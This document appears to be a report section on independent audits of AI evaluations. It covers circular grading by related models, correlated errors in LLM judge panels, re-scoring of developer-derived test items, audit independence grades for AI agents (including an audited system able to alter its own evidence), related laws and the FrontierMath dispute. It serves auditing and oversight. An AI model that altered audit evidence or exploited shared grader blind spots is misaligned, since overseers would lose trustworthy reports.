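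In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Walden and colleagues (2026) had a model write a checklist of questions that a good research report should answer, then scored 59 report-writing systems on how many they covered. Ten of the systems used Llama to draw up a similar list before writing. When Llama also wrote the checklist, these ten received inflated scores, and the ranking had a τ of only 0.32 with the one from a human-written checklist. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the checklist, the inflation disappeared and τ rose to 0.73.

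Changing model families worked here, but Claude may also simply have written a better checklist. The researchers expect that Claude-based systems would have benefited from Claude's checklist, but none took part. The advantage was also smaller against fully human scoring, where τ was 0.51 for both checklists, although Claude's ordered the top systems better.

To prevent circular grading, Dietz and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators avoid a grading procedure if the tested system may contain it or something closely related. They can reserve one model family for grading, though overlap between companies' training data may leave some bias. A stronger option is to have several models vote, excluding any that share lineage with the tested system. An auditor can use the tests of model origin to decide which votes to exclude. Dietz and colleagues also recommend human judgments as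 an independent check, particularly on systems that may have absorbed the grader's preferences.

### How many opinions a panel provides

Voting helps less than the number of graders suggests. If each grader's errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two graders' errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ graders has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + (n-1)\rho\right)$$

Independent graders would have a variance of only $\sigma^2/n$. The panel is therefore as precise as a smaller number of independent graders, called the effective number:

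$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

| Graders | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.2 |

However many graders join, the effective number can't exceed $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.44, that is 2.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured these correlations for nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and 100 people had labelled each of the 1,000 items. The average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine graders equivalent to 2.18 independent graders. On RewardBench, where the task is to choose the better of two responses, the correlation was 0.44, equivalent to 1.99 independent graders.

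All nine models agreed on 319 of the sentence items, and the human majority disagreed with them on 9% of those. Independent graders of the same ability would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points, but an auditor needs trusted answers to find out which member is best.

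Adding graders from the same family helps less when their errors are more alike. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, used a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, and the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent graders. It still outperformed every individual member.

The effective number describes random error, and voting reduces a bias that the graders share even less. If nine related graders each give the audited model three points too many, their average is also three points too high. The average is just as far off if only three of the nine favour the model, by nine points each. In that case, dropping those three votes removes the bias and reduces precision only slightly. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, changing which families were on the panel changed 18.5% of the outcomes,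 compared with a panel balanced between families.

Ignoring the correlation can also create false findings. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, drew samples of 100 comparisons, each with ten graders' votes. On one category of questions, they found a significant difference in 79% of the samples when they counted all 1,000 votes as independent, and in 52% when they treated each comparison as one observation. The auditor should therefore calculate her margin of error from the number of test items, not the number of votes.

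### Shared errors between companies

Choosing graders from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors. In Kohli's sentence experiment, errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Using only the best model from each of the seven families lowered the effective number to 1.93. Kohli also cites an earlier study of more than 350 models, in which models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

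Newer models' errors look no more independent. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent graders. Errors were much less correlated between leading models and small open ones, at 0.07.

Wrong labels could produce much of this pattern, even if the graders' mistakes were independent. If three graders each pick the better response 96% of the time, but 4% of the labels are wrong, then all three will usually choose correctly on the mislabeled pairs and be marked wrong. Each grader then appears to be 92% accurate, and their measured errors have a correlation of 0.46. A weaker grader that is right only 66% of the time would have a correlation of about 0.09 with them.

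Hossain and colleagues used the second version of RewardBench, whose labels give some reason for concern. Kohli avoided this version because LLMs had labeled several categories. The labels for factual questions came from GPT-4o and Claude, which are related to two of the three graders. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of random label errors, but on ten weaker open graders, where a few wrong labels make little difference.

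Wrong labels are a less convincing explanation for the second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. The three leading models were only 71% accurate on it, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. By the same calculation, about a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong to explain this. It seems more likely that the models share a standard that differs from the labels, in which case adding a fourth leading model would mostly repeat that standard.

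Mixing strong and weak graders increases independence but can reduce accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

Human graders also share errors, but apparently fewer. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the sentence tasks were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. An auditor can measure how correlated her own panel's errors are by having people grade a sample of the answers first. In Kohli's data, the estimate stabilized after about 200 items. The same sample would show whether any grader is more generous to the audited model than people are.

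## Using the tests in a third-party audit

An auditor with 500 questions to trace can't run every test described so far, and usually doesn't need to. She can start with inexpensive checks that require no permission, and stop when the answer is clear. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit of frontier AI costs $300,000 to $600,000. Tracing the questions is only a small part of that work.

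### Six steps in order of cost

| Step | Access it needs | What to report after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask who or what produced each question, answer key, grade and filter | Answers from the contractor and the developer | Origin unknown, and who declined to answer |
| Check dates and drafts | The contractor's version history | No drafts, so a text match can't show who copied whom |
| Match the text | None for public text; the developer's permission for its output log | Log not searched (which differs from "no match found") |
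| Run watermark and style tests on the whole set | The developer's detector for a watermark; sample texts for style | No watermark test, style evidence only |
| Test the lineage of every model used | Weights or a fingerprint of them; at the least, answers | Relationship unknown, so treat the model as related |
| Re-score | Results for each item, from the audited model and from unrelated ones | Total score only, with no estimate of the effect |

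The auditor should ask where the questions will come from before anyone writes them. The contract can require the contractor to record which person or model wrote each question, which one supplied the answer, and whether any model helped decide which items to keep. The contractor should include model versions and dates in the record, and save prompts and drafts. The auditor also has to ask the developer which other companies' models supplied text or scores for its training, since the contractor can't know that. If the contractor says the developer's chatbot wrote all 500 questions, the auditor doesn't need to trace their origin and can move on to measuring the effect.

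The log search has to wait until the audited model has taken the test, because the search can reveal the questions to the developer. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test inputs and outputs without the auditor's consent. A log search requires the auditor to give part of that consent, so the auditor should limit it in writing to the search.

The lineage step covers the models that wrote the questions, supplied the answer key, graded the replies or filtered the items, as well as the reference models the auditor will use for re-scoring. A reference model that shares the audited model's mistakes would also share its advantage, so comparing their scores would hide that advantage.

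Every step from text matching onwards involves a threshold, and an auditor who sets it after seeing the scores can pick one that gives the result she expects. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria in advance, as scientists do. Here that means fixing the thresholds, the groups of items and the re-scoring rule before the audited model is evaluated.

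If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an adverse inference. They cite the standards that govern when financial auditors qualify their opinions, ISA 705 internationally and AS 3105 in the United States. For test data, a reasonable adverse inference is that the score doesn't count as independent evidence. A refusal isn't enough to conclude that the developer's chatbot wrote the questions. If the company has a good reason to refuse, such as the privacy of other customers, the auditor can propose a narrower search. Either way, the refusal belongs in the report's scope section, where Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list what they excluded and why.

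How much an auditor may take on trust depends on the level of assurance she claims. Brundage and colleagues define four levels. At the lowest, auditors largely accept what the company tells them, so a developer's statement that it found no matches in its log might be enough. At the next level, conclusions have to rest mainly on direct evidence, which would call for a search with planted questions. Even at that level, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues consider the third level very difficult at present and the fourth infeasible.

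Checking the answer key may sometimes be a better use of the budget than tracing, since wrong keys caused most of the self-bias in *Silencer*. A chemist who spends ten minutes on each of the 500 questions can check the whole key in about 83 hours, or two working weeks.

### Re-scoring a test of 1,000 items

Suppose the checks flag 200 of a test's 1,000 items as probably developer-derived. The audited model scores 84% overall.

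| | 200 flagged items | 800 other items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | 95% | 81.25% | 13.75 points |
| Unrelated reference models | 85% | 80% | 5 points |

If the auditor simply discarded the flagged items, the score would drop to 81.25%. That would be unfair to the developer, because the flagged items are also easier for models with no connection to it. The reference models show by how much. Writing $A$ for the audited model's score, $R$ for the reference models' average, $F$ for flagged items and $U$ for unflagged ones,

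$$\text{excess} = (A_F - A_U) - (R_F - R_U) = 13.75 - 5 = 8.75 \text{ points}$$

The flagged items make up a fifth of the test, so the excess is worth 1.75 points of the total.

Part of the excess could be luck. With one reference model, and treating all the results as independent, its 95% margin of error is about 7 points. With five reference models that make independent mistakes, the margin would be about 5 points. Models' mistakes overlap, though, so the true margin is probably between 5 and 7 points.

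The audited model may also have been trained on the flagged items, which would raise its score on them regardless of who wrote them. Dates can sometimes rule this out. Or the flagged items may mostly cover a subject the model knows well. If most of them are about solvents, for example, the auditor can compare the model's scores on flagged and unflagged items about solvents only.

The flagging method can create an excess by itself. If the auditor flagged items whose wording the audited model predicted well, she may have selected the items it was most likely to answer correctly. Flags based on drafts, dates or a log search don't have this problem.

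The audited model's score of 95% on the flagged items is close to the maximum, where points are harder to gain, so the scale might also affect the result. Comparing odds instead of percentages allows for this. The reference models' odds of a right answer are 1.42 times as high on the flagged items. Applying the same ratio to the audited model's 81.25% predicts 86% on those items, which leaves an excess of 9 points. The choice of scale therefore makes little difference.

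Flagging errors, by contrast, make the estimate too low. Suppose 90% of the flagged items and 5% of the rest are developer-derived. The two groups then differ less than the auditor thinks, and the excess per developer-derived item is 8.75/(0.90 − 0.05), or 10.3 points. With 220 such items in the test, the effect on the total is about 2.3 points instead of 1.75.

To find the cause, she can have an expert redo the key for the 200 flagged items. Suppose the expert finds 12 wrong answers in the key. The audited model repeated ten of them and gave the true answer once, so it loses nine marks and falls from 190 to 181, or 90.5%. The reference models, on average, matched one of the wrong answers and gave nine true ones, so they gain eight marks and rise from 170 to 178, or 89%. The excess shrinks to (90.5 − 81.25) − (89 − 80) = 0.25 points, so the errors in the key explain practically all of the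 original excess.

The corrected total is 83.1%, 0.9 points below the original score. The old key had raised the audited model's score by 0.9 points and lowered the reference models' scores by 0.8. The 1.75-point excess combines these two effects, so it measures the audited model's advantage over the reference models, and subtracting all of it from the audited model's score would overcorrect. This could change the result when there is a fixed pass mark. If the mark were 83%, the model would pass on the corrected key but fail if the auditor subtracted the full 1.75 points.

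### Grading the independence of an audit

Professional codes usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) instead proposes three separate grades from 0 to 3, designed for audits of AI agents, which are systems that use tools and act with little supervision.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system | Who could alter the evidence without detection |
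|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited system or its operators | Model family, version, tools and hosting | The audited system itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or provider, who control ordinary logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, by inventing records before anyone signs them |
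| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, that appoints and pays the auditor | No trained component, and anyone can repeat the main checks | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produced the records |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three grades, because someone who wants an undeserved good result needs only one weak point. An audit gets a 0 if the auditor runs the audited company's model on the system's own account of its behaviour, even if a regulator appointed the auditor.

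Ghanem and Al-Bander cap the grade for shared components at 1 if a company doesn't disclose where its model came from. An auditor can apply the same cap when a contractor doesn't remember which chatbot she used. They also give grade 0 to a model that audits invoices drafted by a model from the same family, which is close to a model taking a test written by a model from its own family.

In the laboratory audit, an outside firm paid by the developer would get a 2 for control. If its findings depend on the developer's ordinary output log, the evidence and the audit both get a 1, however unrelated the grader is. A better evidence grade wouldn't show that the search covered the whole log. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the observation finished, what it covered and what it left out. For a log search, that means naming the products and months it covered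 and left out.

The case for grading shared components separately comes from reliability engineering. When several reviewers depend on the same component, some faults get past all of them together. Let $\gamma$ be the chance that a shared component makes every reviewer miss a fault, and $q$ the chance that a reviewer misses it for some other reason. The chance that all $k$ reviewers miss it is

$$\gamma + (1 - \gamma)\,q^k$$

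Adding reviewers shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves $\gamma$ unchanged, so the share of faults missed can't fall below $\gamma$. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that each reviewer alone misses 10% of faults. At grade 2 for shared components, $\gamma$ is 4.6%. Two reviewers then miss 4.9% of faults, compared with 1% if they were fully independent. Three miss slightly more than 4.6%, and even a hundred can't do better than 4.6%. The minimum is 9.0% at grade 0, 7.0% at grade 1 and 0.5% at grade 3. In a test of chemistry knowledge, the fault might be a misconception that the question writer, the audited model and the grader all share. Adding graders from the same family won't expose it.

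These figures depend on the share of misses that Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed come from common causes: 90%, 70%, 46% and 5% for the four grades. Only the 46% draws on measurements of AI models. It comes from the nine graders that Kohli found equivalent to about two, and they were comparing texts, not auditing. Even that figure is an upper limit, because the same measurements also fit a model in which some faults are harder to spot than others. In that model, adding reviewers keeps lowering the miss rate, and nine reviewers miss 0.94% of faults instead of about 4.6%. Only data from panels of three or more reviewers could distinguish the two models.

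The paper uses the same assumptions to compare an outside firm with an in-house team. An outside firm that uses the audited system's own model family would find and report 8.9% of the faults the system missed, in the worst of four types of fault. An in-house team with unrelated tools and secure records would find and report 51.6%. A less generous assumption about those tools lowers the in-house figure to 30.6%, which is still well above the outside firm's. These percentages don't predict how a real audit would perform.

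That comparison also raises a problem for the rule that an audit's lowest grade is its overall grade. The in-house team gets grades of 1, 3 and 3, for an overall 1. An audit with 2 on all three gets an overall 2 but finds only 45.8% in the worst case. The order reverses under the less generous assumption, so the model doesn't show which audit is better. For this reason, Ghanem and Al-Bander ask auditors to publish all three grades, and readers of an audit report should look at them before the summary.

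### What audit proposals and laws require

Most existing requirements concern who pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to have no direct stake in the company, audit firms not to depend heavily on one client, and payment never to depend on the findings. They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. They suggest protecting the tests with canary data and a promise not to train on test material. These safeguards keep the test from reaching the model, but a contractor's spreadsheet could meet all of them even if the developer's chatbot wrote every question in it.

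*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader definition. Evaluators are independent if they can use their own judgement and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure, which includes test datasets and scoring tools. Scoring tools belong in the definition because an evaluation with independently written questions still isn't independent if someone else controls the grading. In a 2025 joint exercise by government AI institutes, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the institutes leading the exercise ran them and scored the results with their own tools. Automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Adan and colleagues note that the evaluators best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the tools.

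In the European Union, providers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice to meet their duties under the AI Act. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki says the code requires independent external evaluators unless a company's model is similarly safe to one that already complies or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies have to document external evaluations in a report they submit before release. That report would be a natural place to state who wrote the test items and answer key and who assigned the grades. However, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* exempts the lighter, often automated tests that companies run during development from the appendix that governs model evaluations.

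California and New York already had safety laws for large AI developers, but Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond the audit fee, which can't depend on the result.

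Those conditions are financial, so an auditor could meet both and still let the developer's model write the questions and grade the replies. Two other provisions might help. The law firm Wilson Sonsini writes that developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish. An auditor could argue that this covers the output log, at least for a search limited to her test items, but a developer could dispute that the log is necessary. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes a duty to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted criteria for frontier AI audits that were detailed enough to use. If the profession adopts a rule on the origin of test items before 2028,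 the Illinois duty might include it without any change to the law. Such a rule could be based on financial auditing, which already requires auditors to test information that comes from the client.

According to Wilson Sonsini, the Illinois audit also concerns compliance with the law's framework requirements, so the auditor may spend much of her time checking the developer's own risk assessments. She would then need to ask whether the developer's models wrote or graded the tests behind those assessments or any tests of her own.

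### A disclosure form and its blind spot

A standard form could prompt evaluators to state where their items came from. The most detailed recent form is in *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026), which sorts contamination into five types according to the remedy that fails against each.

| Type | What reaches the model | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any form | Keep the test private |
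| Derivative | The document from which someone wrote the item | Track sources; require facts from several of them |
| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks the model to predict | Use events still open when training data ended |
| Distributional | The general pattern of such items | Change names and numbers, and compare scores |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | Isolate the model and review its actions |

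Keeping a test private prevents only the direct type. For example, a model trained on published case reports can still score higher on a private medical test written from those reports.

Their form accompanies each published score and has four fields: results for subgroups, the tools and attempts the model was allowed, the controls for each type of contamination, and whether others can regenerate the test. Evaluators may enter "unknown", but should state whether nobody could find out, nobody checked, or someone withheld the answer.

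The form would probably not show that a chatbot wrote the laboratory questions. Nobody published them, so the evaluator could truthfully report that direct contamination was controlled. The model had no tools during the test, so it couldn't look anything up. The derivative entry covers source documents such as safety manuals, not who turned them into questions. Rewording the items, the remedy for distributional contamination, might reduce an advantage from familiar phrasing, but it would not correct wrong answers in the key.

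Of the form's four fields, the regeneration field comes closest to recording where the test data came from. If the evaluator published the procedure that produced the items, it would name the chatbot and the prompt. But the form also accepts "no procedure published". This gap exists because the form defines contamination as information reaching the model, which excludes text going from a model into the test. A fifth field for the origin of the question, key, grade and filter would close the gap, and it could use the same three reasons for "unknown".

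Angulo and colleagues also measured how much evaluators already disclose. Two outside coders read 41 documents. For the first capability score in each, they recorded whether the document fully reported, mentioned or omitted each item on the form. The final figures cover 38 documents: 12 system cards, 19 benchmark papers and seven third-party reports. None addressed all five types. Only 13% fully reported the tools and attempts, and 5% fully reported controls for direct contamination.

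None of the documents fully reported controls for derivative contamination, the entry most closely related to the origin of test items. About a fifth of the benchmark papers mentioned it, but no system card or third-party report did. The coders often disagreed on other entries, but on this one they agreed in 79% of the documents they coded independently, mostly that there was nothing to find. There were only seven third-party reports, and each may discuss sources in connection with a later score, so the result shows that the omission is common but doesn't establish how common.

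The six-step procedure has not been tested as a whole. The studies it draws on tested individual steps, mostly for other purposes, and none of the audits or evaluations described so far is known to have applied all six steps to its own test items.

### The FrontierMath dispute

A developer can have too much influence over a test even if people wrote every question. The research organisation Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 set a record on it in December 2024. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the questions and owns them. OpenAI also has the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch held back.

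Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the writer complains that Epoch hadn't told the contractors about the funding. The writer believes most of them thought that the questions would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test. The writer had also heard second-hand that OpenAI used the problems for validation (checking its models during development), and knew of no agreement that forbade training on them.

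Epoch replied that it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to train on the material, and OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu promising future contributors clearer information about funding and access. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's reported score was accurate but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the held-back problems.

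These accounts show that OpenAI had the opportunity to misuse the problems, but not that it did. Mathematicians wrote the problems, so text matching, watermark checks and style tests would not have flagged them. An auditor should therefore use her form to ask who paid for each item, who owns it and who has seen the answers, as well as who wrote it.

Validation could raise a score even if the company kept its promise not to train on the problems. Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, each able to solve a quarter of such problems, and releases the one that does best on the 250 problems the company can see. If the versions' results vary independently, the winner's score will be about 4 points too high on average, by luck. The 50 held-back problems would give an unbiased but very imprecise score. The gap between the two sets would have to reach about 13 points before the auditor could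 rule out chance at the usual 95% level, so she would probably miss a 4-point inflation.
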